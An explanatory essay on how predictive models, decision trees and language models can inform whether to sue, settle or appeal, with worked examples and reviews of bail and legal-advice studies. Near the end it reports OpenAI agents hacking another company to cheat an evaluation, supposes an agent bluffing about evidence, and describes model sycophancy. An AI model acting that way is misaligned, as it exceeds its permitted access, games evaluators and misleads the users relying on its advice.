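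The company's lawyers might know that its warehouse manager will make a poor witness. They could tell a language model, which could take this into account. But the records of the 200 earlier cases probably don't show which companies privately expected a witness to do badly, so nobody can count how often such companies lost.

### Forecasting a result and changing it

Even a perfect forecast might not tell the company how to improve its chances. Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate the difference with two decisions about rain. Someone who sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella needs only a forecast. Someone who considers paying for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether rain dances cause rain. They write the effect of a decision as

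dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂X₀)

where π is the payoff, X₀ the decision and Y the outcome, in this case rain. The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the direct value of the decision, which depends on the outcome and so requires a prediction. The part in brackets is the value of any change that the decision makes to the outcome, and estimating it requires knowledge of causes. An umbrella has no effect on the rain, so the part in brackets is zero. A rain dance is useless unless it brings rain, so the direct value is zero.

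Their real example of an umbrella decision is hip and knee replacement for older Americans. Recovery takes months, so the operation does little for a patient who will soon die of something else. About 4% of patients died between one and twelve months after surgery, but among the 1% with the highest predicted risk, more than 40% did. A surgeon could use that forecast without knowing what caused the deaths.

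The choice between paying $400,000 and going to trial is mostly an umbrella decision, because paying wouldn't change how the court would have ruled. A good estimate of the supplier's chances therefore helps the company directly. But refusing to pay might lead the supplier to spend more on its case, which could change those chances.

Hiring an expert witness is more like a rain dance. Suppose the records show that companies with an expert won 62% of their cases and companies without one won 42%. The difference could arise even if experts had no effect at all:

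| | Strong defence | Weak defence | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an expert | won 56 of 80 | won 6 of 20 | won 62 of 100 |
| Without an expert | won 21 of 30 | won 21 of 70 | won 42 of 100 |

Companies won 70% of the cases with a strong defence and 30% of those with a weak one, whether or not they had an expert, but they hired experts more often when the defence was strong. If the records don't show how strong each defence was, a model's forecast of better results for companies with experts is correct, but the company would be wrong to expect a gain of 20 points from hiring one. Moving the case to another court raises the same problem, because companies that managed to do so may have had better cases to begin with.

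More data of the same kind won't solve this problem. Copus and colleagues write that machine learning does not correct the bias from omitted variables, such as the strength of the defence in this example. Researchers need an experiment, or circumstances that work like one, such as a court assigning judges at random. They can then compare the judges' results to see what difference the choice of judge makes, and machine learning can make those estimates more precise.

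Celona and colleagues are therefore right that a model trained only to predict can't show what would change the odds. Their claim that only a person can supply this knowledge is less convincing, because no lawyer has seen the same case tried both with and without an expert. A language model can suggest hiring an expert, much as a lawyer would, but usually neither could point to a measured effect of doing so.

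### The bail study

The strongest evidence against scepticism about AI forecasts comes from bail decisions. After an arrest, a US judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial, based largely on what the defendant would do if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a model on past cases from New York City. They then simulated releasing the defendants with the lowest predicted risk instead of those the judges chose. The simulated policy could cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the share of defendants jailed, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. The study counted failure to appear in court as crime.

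These gains are hard to verify because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if the judge had released them. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes this as the difficulty of testing a new system on data that the old system produced. Researchers call it the selective labels problem. Settlement selection is similar, except that the parties' choice to settle, rather than a judge's decision, hides what the verdict would have been.

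The bail researchers used differences between judges to test the model without guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80, and the court assigns cases almost at random, so both judges see similar people. The researchers know how the lenient judge's 90 behaved. They have the model pick the 10 it rates riskiest to jail, then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 the strict judge released. If the model's 80 commit fewer crimes, the model has chosen better than the strict judge.

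This method can test only what happens when the model jails more people than the lenient judge did. To simulate releasing people whom judges had jailed, the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved, using released defendants with similar records. If judges had noticed something worrying that the records left out, those estimates would understate the risk. The 24.7% and 41.9% figures therefore rest on more assumptions than the comparison between judges does, and no court had followed the model's choices.

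*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a less favourable result from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In about 1,900 bail hearings, chance determined whether the judge saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment. This made the two groups comparable, so the researchers could calculate limits on how well the recommendations would have done alone, even though some outcomes were unknown. Following the recommendations automatically would have produced more errors than the judge made in predicting who would miss court or commit a violent crime. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results, though that test used a model from 2024 or earlier.

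Differences between the systems may explain part of the gap. The assessment uses nine factors and a fixed formula, while the New York model could learn complicated patterns from the data. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find mixed evidence that machine learning predicts crime better than older methods. The assessment's recommendations also include a policy choice about how much risk the county will tolerate. In hearings where the judge didn't see the recommendations, 36% were for cash bail, while the judge imposed it 25% of the time. Some of the errors may therefore come from a strict threshold, which a county could change without having to improve the forecasts.

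Two of the New York researchers remain optimistic. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, calculated that algorithms in criminal justice and several other fields would bring large benefits at no net public cost. But they also call for more development and careful evaluation, and don't conclude that governments should necessarily expand these uses yet.

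The New York study suggests that judges' extra information does not always give them the better forecast. But bail suits prediction unusually well. Judges make millions of bail decisions a year, the choice is narrow, and courts can record whether a released defendant came back. By contrast, the company has only 200 earlier cases, and the parties decided which disputes ended up among them.

A similar test might be possible for lawsuits. If a court assigns cases at random and some of its judges press parties to settle less than others do, some disputes that usually settle would go to trial before those judges, and researchers could see the outcomes.

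### Lawyers' experience and private data

Lawyers face most of the same gaps. They don't find out how a court would have ruled in the cases they settled, and they seldom learn the terms of other firms' settlements. An experienced lawyer may remember thirty similar disputes, but a database would provide a larger and more carefully chosen comparison group. People are also inconsistent, and Mullainathan points to research showing that the same judge treats similar cases differently from day to day. Lawyers have the advantage of knowing the client's documents and witnesses, but a client can share much of that information with an AI system.

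Private records could narrow the gaps for both. An insurer has files on the claims it settled as well as those it fought, including the sums it paid. An arbitration body or complaints service may keep similar records, like the Japanese services whose data Tamura used to forecast settlements. Someone with such files on the 1,000 disputes in the earlier example could see that 600 claims were strong and that nearly all of those were missing from the court records. The malpractice and New York City settlement studies show that researchers can learn from confidential files when they get access.

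Files on settled cases still contain no verdicts, so someone has to judge how each case would have ended, as the medical experts did. The settlement amounts also depend on how the files' owner usually handles claims. An insurer known for fighting every claim will settle for less than one known for paying quickly, so its records would be misleading for a company with a different reputation. The company in the contract dispute probably has no such records and would have to get them from an insurer or another organisation that handles many similar claims. The supplier may be dealing with the same organisation.

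## How to work out whether to sue, settle or appeal

A party that knows its chances still has to choose what to do, and decision analysis is a procedure for making that choice. *Decision Analysis for the Professional* (McNamee and Celona, 2008) starts with three questions: what the alternatives are, what the decision-maker knows about them, and what value to use in choosing between them. An analyst puts the answers into a decision tree, calculates what each alternative is worth, and varies the inputs to see which ones would change the choice.

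Suppose a small manufacturer is suing a haulage firm that dropped and ruined one of its machines. The manufacturer's lawyers see a 60% chance that the court will hold the firm liable. If it does, it will award $1,000,000 if it accepts a claim for lost profits and $400,000 if it doesn't. The lawyers consider these two awards equally likely. The trial will cost the manufacturer $150,000, win or lose. The haulage firm offers $250,000 to settle.

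### Drawing the tree

The tree starts with the choice between accepting the offer and going to trial. Accepting leads straight to $250,000. The trial branch splits into "liable" and "not liable", and the liable branch splits again by the size of the award.

| Path after choosing trial | Probability | Award | Award minus trial costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liable, lost profits accepted | 60% × 50% = 30% | $1,000,000 | $850,000 |
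| Liable, lost profits rejected | 60% × 50% = 30% | $400,000 | $250,000 |
| Not liable | 40% | $0 | −$150,000 |

The 50% is a conditional probability, the chance of the larger award given that the firm is liable. According to Celona and colleagues, if people could understand only one concept, Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, would choose conditional probability. Conditional probabilities are easy to get wrong. Suppose the manufacturer's production manager will testify about both the accident and the lost orders. A court that believes her about the accident will probably believe her about the orders too. The lawyers might therefore think a court has a 35% chance of accepting the lost profits overall, but a 50% chance once it has found the firm liable. Using 35% in the tree would make the trial seem worth $54,000 less than it is.

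Multiplying the probabilities along a path can also turn several good chances into a poor one. *Expected Value of a Lawsuit* (Pandya, 2025) gives the example of a smoker with stomach cancer who sues a company over a chemical. He has an 80% chance of surviving a motion to dismiss. There is then a 10% chance that the jury will ignore the company's two defences and hold it liable. If the jury considers them, he must defeat both, and he has a two-thirds chance of defeating one and a three-quarters chance of defeating the other. His overall chance of winning is 0.8 × (0.1 + 0.9 × ⅔ × ¾), or 44%.

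Decision trees for real disputes can be enormous. Oddy (2025), in *Using Decision Analysis To Evaluate A Settlement Offer*, describes an insurance claim in the English courts in which several groups of insurers raised different and sometimes contradictory arguments. His law firm's analysts found more than 20,000 routes the judge could take. They estimated the client's chances on each issue, allowed for costs and delay, and showed the range of possible results to the client's board, which then decided how much risk to accept. Oddy's firm sells this service, and he doesn't say how the claim ended.

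### Putting a price on the trial

The expected value of the manufacturer's trial, in thousands of dollars, is

0.3 × 850 + 0.3 × 250 + 0.4 × (−150) = 270

A risk-neutral party, which cares only about the average result, should therefore refuse $250,000. But the manufacturer, unlike an insurer with hundreds of claims, may be reluctant to turn down $250,000 when it has a 40% chance of spending $150,000 and recovering nothing.

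Decision analysts represent this reluctance with a utility function, which assigns each sum of money a number for how much the party values it. McNamee and Celona write that an exponential function is a good approximation for many people and companies, within a reasonable range of values. A simple version is

*u*(*x*) = 1 − *e*^(−*x*/*R*)

where *x* is the sum and *R* is the party's risk tolerance, also in dollars. The analyst converts each result to utility, takes the average, and converts that back into a sum of money. This sum is the certainty equivalent, the sure payment that the party values as highly as the gamble. For a risk tolerance of $500,000, again in thousands, the calculation is

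0.3*e*^(−850/500) + 0.3*e*^(−250/500) + 0.4*e*^(150/500) ≈ 0.777

−500 × ln(0.777) ≈ 126

The trial is worth only about $126,000 to this party, so it should accept the $250,000.

A risk tolerance of $500,000 means, roughly, that the manufacturer would barely accept an even chance of gaining $500,000 or losing $250,000. *Interpretation of the Risk Tolerance Coefficient in Terms of Maximum Acceptable Loss* offers another way to find the figure, in which a party names the largest loss it would accept a 1-in-20 chance of suffering, whatever the possible gain, and divides it by three. For the manufacturer, that loss would be $1.5 million. McNamee and Celona also give rules of thumb for companies, such as one-sixth of equity, which would give $500,000 for a manufacturer with $3 million in equity. But they compare these rules with figures from only three companies, all large oil and chemical businesses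 in the 1970s, and they warn that companies vary widely.

Fortunately the manufacturer doesn't need an exact figure:

| Risk tolerance | Value of going to trial | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | $41,000 | Accept |
| $500,000 | $126,000 | Accept |
| $1 million | $190,000 | Accept |
| $2 million | $229,000 | Accept |
| $5 million | $253,000 | Refuse |
| Risk-neutral | $270,000 | Refuse |

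The answer changes at a risk tolerance of about $4.2 million, so the manufacturer only needs to know whether its risk tolerance is above or below that figure. McNamee and Celona recommend this kind of test because people find their own risk tolerance hard to state. They also consider the exponential function unreliable when some results are much larger than the risk tolerance. Here the best result is 1.7 times the risk tolerance, so the manufacturer's owners should look at the three possible results as well as the $126,000.

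Standard finance theory holds that managers should go by expected value rather than be cautious, because shareholders who own many companies can spread their risks. McNamee and Celona reply that employees, managers and suppliers can't spread theirs so easily, and may want compensation for working with a company that takes big gambles. The finance argument is also weak for a manufacturer whose owners have most of their money in it.

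Time matters too, because the haulage firm would pay a settlement now, while a court would order payment later. Suppose the manufacturer discounts future money at 5% a year and must pay its trial costs now. If the average award of $420,000 arrives in a year, it is worth $400,000 today, or exactly $250,000 after costs. If the award takes two years, the trial is worth about $231,000, and even a risk-neutral manufacturer should settle unless the court adds interest.

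### Testing the answer

An analyst can find the point at which each input would change the answer. For a risk-neutral party with a chance *p* of proving liability, the trial is worth 700*p* − 150 in thousands of dollars. This equals the offer when *p* is about 57%. The same method gives the other limits, changing one input at a time and ignoring delay:

| Input | Estimate | A risk-neutral party should accept if it is |
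|---|---|---|
| Chance of liability | 60% | below 57% |
| Chance of the larger award, given liability | 50% | below 44% |
| Size of the larger award | $1,000,000 | below $933,000 |
| Trial costs | $150,000 | above $170,000 |

Small errors could reverse the advice to refuse, because lawyers can hardly tell a 60% case from a 57% one, and trials often cost more than planned. But a small error does little harm when the alternatives are so close in value. If the true chance were 55%, the trial would be worth $235,000, and refusing would cost the manufacturer $15,000 on average. The advice for a manufacturer with a risk tolerance of $500,000 is much less sensitive to such errors, since that manufacturer should accept unless its chance of proving liability is above 78%.

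### What more information is worth

The manufacturer could also investigate further before it answers the offer. Imagine that someone could tell it, free and with certainty, whether the court would find the firm liable. There is a 60% chance that the news would be good, in which case the manufacturer would go to trial and gain $550,000 on average. If the news were bad, it would take the $250,000. Before it hears the news, its prospects are worth

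0.6 × 550 + 0.4 × 250 = 430

or $430,000. That is $160,000 more than the trial is worth to a risk-neutral party without the information, so such a party should never pay more than $160,000 to investigate liability. For a party with a risk tolerance of $500,000, the limit is about $118,000.

Real information is less reliable. Suppose a retired judge reviews the file, and her opinion on liability is right 80% of the time, whichever way the court would rule. If she expects the court to find the firm liable, the chance of liability rises to 86% and the trial is worth $450,000. If she expects the court to find no liability, the chance falls to 27% and the manufacturer should settle. Her opinion is worth about $92,000 to a risk-neutral party, provided the offer stays open while she reviews the file.

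Information has no value if it can't change the choice. If the haulage firm had offered $600,000, a risk-neutral manufacturer should have accepted, because a trial would have been worth $550,000 even if the manufacturer were certain to prove liability.

### Starting a suit and appealing a loss

The same tree can be used before there is any offer, when the alternative to suing is to do nothing and receive nothing. A risk-neutral manufacturer should sue if its chance of proving liability is above about 21%, and one with a risk tolerance of $500,000 should sue if that chance is above about 37%. These thresholds leave out the possibility of a later settlement, which makes suing more attractive.

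Suppose the manufacturer goes to trial, loses, and considers an appeal that would cost $60,000. The $150,000 it has already spent on the trial can't be recovered, so it shouldn't affect the decision. If the appeal succeeds, the court will order a new trial with the same costs and chances as the first, worth $270,000 to a risk-neutral party. With a 25% chance of success, the appeal is worth 0.25 × $270,000, or $67,500, slightly more than it costs. With a 20% chance, it is worth only $54,000, and the manufacturer shouldn't appeal. If the manufacturer's risk tolerance is $500,000, it shouldn't appeal in either case.

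### Where the method can mislead

The most obvious weakness is that the probabilities are often guesses. Pandya complains that too many lawyers avoid numbers and use phrases such as "a distinct possibility". One lawyer may use "serious probability" to mean 40% and another to mean 75%. At 40%, the manufacturer's trial is worth $130,000 to a risk-neutral party, and at 75% it is worth $375,000, so the same phrase could justify either choice.

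Putting a number on a guess lets others check it but doesn't make it more accurate. The consultant Marc Victor, an early user of decision analysis in litigation, estimates that the calculations take perhaps a tenth of the effort in a good analysis, according to Heavin and Keet's *A Spectrum of Tools to Support Litigation Risk Assessment*. He thinks much of the benefit comes from making lawyers examine their case in detail. Howard Raiffa, who wrote a leading early textbook, later admitted that he had been so taken with the mathematics that he ignored how to define the problem, the objectives and the alternatives.

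A tree can also leave out something important. The manufacturer's tree ends with the judgment, but the haulage firm can appeal. Suppose the firm would appeal half of the judgments against it, and each appeal would cost the manufacturer $40,000 and carry a 20% chance of wiping out the award. The trial would then be worth $54,000 less, or $216,000, and a risk-neutral party should take the offer.

The haulage firm might also respond to a refusal by raising its offer, which the tree treats as fixed at $250,000. Suppose there is an even chance that it would raise the offer to $320,000. If the old offer would otherwise stay open, even the manufacturer with a risk tolerance of $500,000 should refuse for now. If the firm would otherwise withdraw the offer, that manufacturer should accept immediately. The firm's response may depend in turn on how desperate it thinks the manufacturer is. *Bargaining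 Impediments and Settlement Behavior* describes such negotiations as games that can have complex dynamics even in simple disputes. Heavin and Keet mention software based on game theory, which models how each side responds to the other. Its developer criticises conventional methods for treating the value of a claim as its value at trial. But he sells the software, and his model is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily judge whether it does better.

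Finally, a party may want something other than money, such as a public ruling that it was right or a precedent for later cases. Pandya proposes assigning these things a monetary value and adding it to the award. For the manufacturer with a risk tolerance of $500,000, a public win would have to be worth about $634,000 on top of the award to justify refusing the offer. The owners may find it easier to say whether they would give up that much than to name a price themselves. Some people will reject pricing an apology or a finding of guilt, and the method is of little use to them.

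### How often parties do worse by refusing

People already decide whether to sue, settle or appeal, but Heavin and Keet report that few litigators use decision trees to do it. Celona and colleagues overstate the case when they blame this on law schools not teaching the method, since Pandya wrote his introduction for law students and Heavin and Keet mention a course at the University of Cincinnati.

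*Let's Not Make a Deal* (Kiser, Asher and McShane, 2008) compared awards with rejected settlement proposals in 2,054 California cases that went to trial or arbitration and were reported between 2002 and 2005. The study counted a "decision error" by the claimant if the award was no higher than the defendant's last offer, and one by the defendant if the award was at least as high as the claimant's last demand.

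| | Claimants | Defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did no better than the proposal they refused | 61.2% | 24.3% |
| Average loss when this happened | $43,100 | $1,140,000 |

In the other 14.5% of cases, the award fell between the offer and the demand. Three earlier studies had found similar rates. Error rates varied by type of case. Claimants made errors in 81% of medical malpractice cases, while each side made errors in 44% of contract cases.

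A decision counted as an "error" in the study may have been sound. If a risk-neutral manufacturer rightly refused to settle for $250,000, the refusal would still count as an error 40% of the time. The study is among the materials for the Contra Costa County Bar Association's *A Mediation Skills Workshop*, perhaps because its figures nonetheless look like a strong argument for settling.

On averages calculated from the study's figures, both sides appear to have gained by refusing to settle. The claimants refused offers averaging about $112,000 and won about $536,000 on average, while the defendants had refused demands averaging about $667,000. These figures leave out each side's own legal fees, which could easily have used up the defendants' gain. The amounts were also highly skewed, so a few very large awards probably raised the claimants' average. Most claimants would still have been better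 off accepting, and a cautious claimant should give that more weight than the average.

Kiser and colleagues didn't record whether anyone had used decision analysis, so their study can't show whether it would have helped. The closest comparison is with a separate sample of cases in which one side's lawyer was also a mediator. Claimants with such lawyers made errors in 48.5% of cases. These lawyers may have been better at valuing claims, but they may also have had different clients, and the sample covered a longer period.

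Lawyers and clients rarely gave reasons other than money for refusing to settle. In an earlier study that Kiser and colleagues cite, only 3 of 735 lawyers mentioned a desire for vindication as a reason their case went to trial. The researchers interviewed the lawyers, though, and clients may not tell their lawyers everything.

### From past cases to a choice

In the manufacturer's case, people estimated the probabilities. Bertsimas and Kallus (2014), in *From Predictive to Prescriptive Analytics*, showed how software can go from past data to a recommended action without anyone stating a probability. The general rule is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost, given what is known:

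*z*\*(*x*) = arg min over *z* of E[*c*(*z*; *Y*) | *X* = *x*]

Here *z* is the action, *Y* is the unknown outcome, *x* is what the decision-maker knows, and *c* is the cost of an action under a given outcome, with gains counted as negative costs. E is the average over possible outcomes, and "arg min" means the action with the lowest average cost. For the risk-neutral manufacturer, the cost of accepting is −$250,000 and the expected cost of a trial is −$270,000, so the rule selects the trial. A cautious party would measure costs in utility instead of money.

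Nobody knows the true probabilities, so Bertsimas and Kallus replace the average with a weighted sum over past cases:

Σ *w*ᵢ(*x*) *c*(*z*; *y*ᵢ)

where *y*ᵢ is the outcome of past case *i* and *w*ᵢ(*x*) is its weight, which depends on how similar it is to the present one. The simplest version uses only the closest cases and weights them equally. If three of the ten closest cases had ended in awards of $1,000,000, three in $400,000 and four in nothing, the software would value the trial at $270,000, just as the lawyers did.

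The method accounts for all the possible outcomes rather than a single forecast. Bertsimas and Kallus compared it with the common shortcut of predicting one value and treating it as certain. In a simulated problem about stocking five warehouses, their method approached the best possible decisions, while the shortcut never reached them, however much data it had. The shortcut can be even worse in a lawsuit. The manufacturer will probably prove liability, but treating that as certain would make the trial seem worth $550,000. The manufacturer might then turn down $500,000 for a trial with an expected value of $270,000.

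Bertsimas and Kallus also tested their method on the stock decisions of a media distributor that ships about a billion items a year. The method closed 88% of the gap between a baseline and perfect foresight. This is good evidence that software can prescribe decisions and not only predict outcomes. It counts against the claim by Celona and colleagues that only decision analysis gives solid prescriptions, although both approaches follow the same rule. But people had told the software what its options were and what each result would cost, and the distributor makes the same kind of decision repeatedly. Lawsuits provide far less data, and much of it is skewed because cases that settle differ from cases that go to trial. Refusing an offer may also change the outcome of the case, and Bertsimas and Kallus treat problems where the decision affects the outcome as harder.

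### Which inputs have to come from people

Celona and colleagues want people to set the alternatives, information and preferences, and an AI system then to process the data and select the best alternative within those limits. They consider this safer than giving a system a goal, which it may pursue in ways nobody intended, like a self-driving car that accelerates into an obstacle.

Once someone has filled in the manufacturer's decision tree, a spreadsheet can select the best option. Most of the skill is in producing the inputs, which Celona and colleagues leave to people, for different reasons.

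They ask how an AI system would come up with a new and better alternative, which can matter more than a better forecast. Suppose the manufacturer and the haulage firm go to trial under a high-low agreement, so that the firm will pay at least $250,000 and at most $750,000, whatever the court decides. If the manufacturer has a risk tolerance of $500,000, this agreement is worth about $256,000 to it, slightly more than the settlement and twice as much as an ordinary trial. The firm would pay $25,000 more on average, but it might agree in order to avoid a $1,000,000 judgment.

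A person isn't needed to come up with this option. High-low agreements are a standard device, so a program could include them in a list and test thousands of limits, and a language model can suggest less common arrangements. A person may still be the only one to realise that the manufacturer would gladly accept two years of free haulage instead of cash. People are also needed to decide which alternatives are allowable, because the client has the right to accept or refuse a settlement, and better software won't change who holds that right.

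The case for having lawyers estimate the probabilities is weaker, because the evidence doesn't show that they generally do it better than statistical models. Lawyers may have to supply facts that no record contains, such as the production manager's doubts about her own testimony, but they don't have to turn those facts into a percentage themselves.

Preferences have to come from the party. Guessing them from past behaviour is risky. In an example from McNamee and Celona's textbook, senior managers at Positronics thought their president was much more cautious than he was, because he kept rejecting ventures. He was willing to take risks but believed that the people proposing the ventures had exaggerated the ventures' chances of success. An AI system that learned his risk tolerance from those rejections could easily make the same mistake.

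Asking him directly was also unreliable, because different questions produced considerably different figures for his risk tolerance. The analysts therefore tested a range of values, and the best choice stayed the same across most of it. Software could do the same for the manufacturer by asking its owners a few questions, and asking more only if the answers fell close to $4.2 million.

A company doesn't have to decide its attitude to risk afresh for every dispute. *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes* (Smith, 2004) describes a proposal for a company to declare its utility function once, perhaps in its charter, so that employees can apply it to their decisions. Software could apply it too, and settle a routine claim without anyone stating a preference about that claim. But such a function covers only money. If the haulage firm were the only one in the region that could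 move the manufacturer's heaviest machines, the manufacturer's owners would have to notice that the suit put this relationship at risk and decide how much it was worth to them.

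## What language models do when asked to advise a party

The manufacturer's owners could skip the decision tree and ask a chatbot whether to take the haulage firm's $250,000. Many people with a legal problem now start this way. In a lecture, *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary* (Vos, 2026), the head of civil justice in England and Wales said that almost every litigant consults a language model before seeing a lawyer. Vos gave no figures, and "almost every" may be too strong. But *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) mentions two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of court filings by people without lawyers.

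### From an account to a recommendation

Suppose the owners describe the accident, give the 60% chance of liability and the two equally likely awards of $1,000,000 and $400,000, and ask whether to take the offer.

A language model writes its answer piece by piece, choosing each piece to fit the question and what it has written so far. Many models write out their reasoning first, and some search the web, but nothing in this process requires a complete set of inputs. A chatbot can therefore give a fluent recommendation even when it lacks half the inputs a spreadsheet would need to calculate a decision tree.

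In this example the alternatives come from the question, which mentions only accepting and refusing, though the model may add a counter-offer. The probabilities come from the owners. If they had given none, the model might have offered a phrase such as "a good chance" or a number unsupported by data. Preferences are the easiest input to overlook. The model treats the owners as cautious if it recommends the offer because certainty is valuable, and as risk-neutral if it compares averages and recommends a trial. Either answer could be right, because the better choice changes at a risk tolerance of about $4.2 million and the owners haven't stated theirs.

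The owners also forgot to mention that the trial would cost them $150,000, which one question from the model could have revealed. Without that cost, the trial seems to be worth $420,000 to a risk-neutral party and $276,000 to a more cautious one with a risk tolerance of $500,000, so both should refuse the $250,000 offer. With the cost included, the trial is worth only $126,000 to the cautious party, which would have turned down $250,000 for it.

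A user can reduce the danger by telling the model to build a decision tree before it advises. The model would list the alternatives, give a source for each probability, and ask about costs and attitude to risk, and only then calculate. Missing inputs are easier to spot in a tree than in a paragraph of advice. Celona and colleagues' survey lists probabilistic modelling as something ChatGPT could do when prompted, so this was already possible at the time. But a tree built from one side's account still contains only what that side chose to mention.

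Models can also fill gaps in the facts. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott et al., 2026) compares how three OpenAI models answered someone who had shouted "I resign" at a manager and walked out. GPT-2, from 2019, rambled about enjoying ten years at the company. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, said it was not a lawyer and offered general information. GPT-5.5, from 2026, answered that the employer would very likely treat this as an immediate resignation, assuming the user was in California, though the user hadn't mentioned a location. Because the model stated its assumption, a user in Texas could correct it.

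### Which claims about capability still hold

A single language model can now discuss a resignation, a visa and a ruined machine without special training for any of them, and it can work out that someone who storms out may regret it and want the job back. Celona and colleagues' 2025 claim that common-sense knowledge and general ability remained "theoretical only" in AI is out of date. Models still make foolish mistakes, but a client choosing an adviser in late 2026 can't rule them out for having no common sense.

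Language models also routinely suggest alternatives that the user didn't mention, such as payment in instalments, although Celona and colleagues doubted that an AI system could find new ones. Kalish describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents found an alternative that nobody had offered them when they hacked into another company during an evaluation. OpenAI called the agents "hyperfocused" and described them as acting deliberately to cheat the evaluation.

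The incident also counts against the paper's statement that a computer cannot deviate from its instructions, at least if "instructions" means what its operators wanted. Celona and colleagues did warn that results can be surprising. Their proposal that people specify the allowable alternatives looks sensible here, because an agent told only to get the manufacturer the most money might bluff about evidence that doesn't exist.

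An AI system still has to learn a client's preferences by asking, as a lawyer does, so how well models ask questions matters a good deal.

### How well models question a client

*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models by having them interview simulated clients. Twenty-five legal experts took 461 Chinese and US court cases and wrote two versions of the facts in each: the client's own account, in everyday language and often mistaken, and the facts as the court had found them. The model could see neither version. It could question the client for up to ten turns and then had to write a memo analysing the case. Other language models graded the results against the experts' lists of questions a good lawyer would ask and legal points the memo should cover.

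| Model | Facts collected | Expected questions asked | Facts treated correctly | Legal issues resolved | Claims supported by the interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| LegalOne-8B | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.27 |

GPT-5.5 came first overall, and LegalOne-8B, a small model built for law, came last. The interview supported most of what the leading models wrote. Their greater weakness was failing to ask about some facts and mishandling some of the answers. GPT-5.5 collected 84% of the facts but treated only 58% of them correctly. Correct treatment could mean, for example, noting that a court might not accept the client's version.

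The experts built their lists from finished court cases, so a human lawyer with ten turns would probably miss things too, and these scores don't show that models are worse than lawyers. Developers have also released stronger models since the study appeared in June 2026. But models with greater general ability may not automatically be better at asking questions. Three OpenAI models, including GPT-5.5, scored between 0.54 and 0.58 on asking the expected questions, and no other model scored above 0.43.

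Each simulated client had cooperative, dependent, withdrawn and adversarial versions. Models did worse with dependent clients, who defer to the lawyer, and with withdrawn clients, who are reluctant to explain. These clients need guidance most and are unlikely to object if the model misjudges their attitude to risk.

Few studies directly compare language models with lawyers. In one, *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025), several models and a human expert advised a client with a consumer complaint. Evaluators found ChatGPT 3.5's advice reasonably structured but generic, without details such as what a legal notice should contain. Overall, the models still did relatively well. The task suited them because it mostly required listing standard steps, from contacting the seller to filing a case online. The study included only one human expert, so it is weak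 evidence about lawyers in general.

### Agreeing with the user

Language models tend to agree with the people who use them, which researchers call sycophancy. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) mentions a common explanation, which is that developers train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people like to hear that they are right.

The wording of a question can therefore change the answer. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) summarises several earlier experiments. In one, adding "Are you sure?" could make a model abandon a correct answer. In another, a user's opinion could override the model's knowledge, whether or not the user claimed to be an expert. First-person opinions had more influence than third-person ones. The manufacturer's owners might therefore get a more candid answer by describing the dispute as someone else's, or by asking what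 the haulage firm's lawyer would argue.

Those experiments were not specifically about legal advice, but Zhang and colleagues found the same problem in their legal interviews. In their example, a client has a theory about why something is legally invalid, and the model asks questions that invite the client to confirm it. The model then presents the theory as a conclusion in the memo, whereas a competent lawyer would distinguish the client's feelings from what the client can prove.

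*Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* points out that people expect an attorney to take a side, but that a model playing this role may leave out legally relevant information. The manufacturer may need a one-sided argument in court, but such an argument is a bad basis for deciding whether to go to trial. Suppose its true chance of proving liability is 50%, which makes the trial worth $200,000 to a risk-neutral party. If the model matches the owners' confidence and puts the chance at 65%, the trial will seem worth $305,000. The owners will then refuse the $250,000 offer and end up $50,000 worse off on average.

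### How often chatbots give legal advice

Escher and colleagues tested whether chatbots give advice that US courts reserve for lawyers. They collected 65 cases in which a court had ruled on whether someone without a licence had practised law, in fields such as immigration, bankruptcy and family law. They turned each case into a short conversation, with a first-person account of the problem and three requests for the kind of help at issue. They gave these conversations to 23 models released between 2023 and 2026. Another language model judged whether each of the 26,910 replies applied the law to the user's own situation or gave only general information.

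By this test, 58.4% of the replies contained legal advice. The rate ranged from 20.3% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 88.5% for DeepSeek R1, and newer models gave advice more often. The researchers wrote the requests to elicit advice, so these rates don't measure how often models give it in ordinary conversations. The automated judge agreed with the two human annotators less often than the annotators agreed with each other.

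Company policy, as well as ability, explains some of the increase. In its 2023 principles, Anthropic told its models to avoid seeming to give specific legal advice and to suggest a lawyer. In the 2026 version, it compares its model to a friend with a lawyer's knowledge. Claude Fable 5, released after the change, gave advice 36 percentage points more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, released before it. The two models differ in other ways, so the policy change may not explain the whole gap.

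About 81% of replies also suggested a lawyer or legal aid organisation, though only 61.5% did so firmly. Escher and colleagues write that newer models do this less often, but the trend was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.077). The drop within conversations was clearer, with the rate falling from the first reply to the second in 22 of the 23 models, typically by about 13 percentage points.

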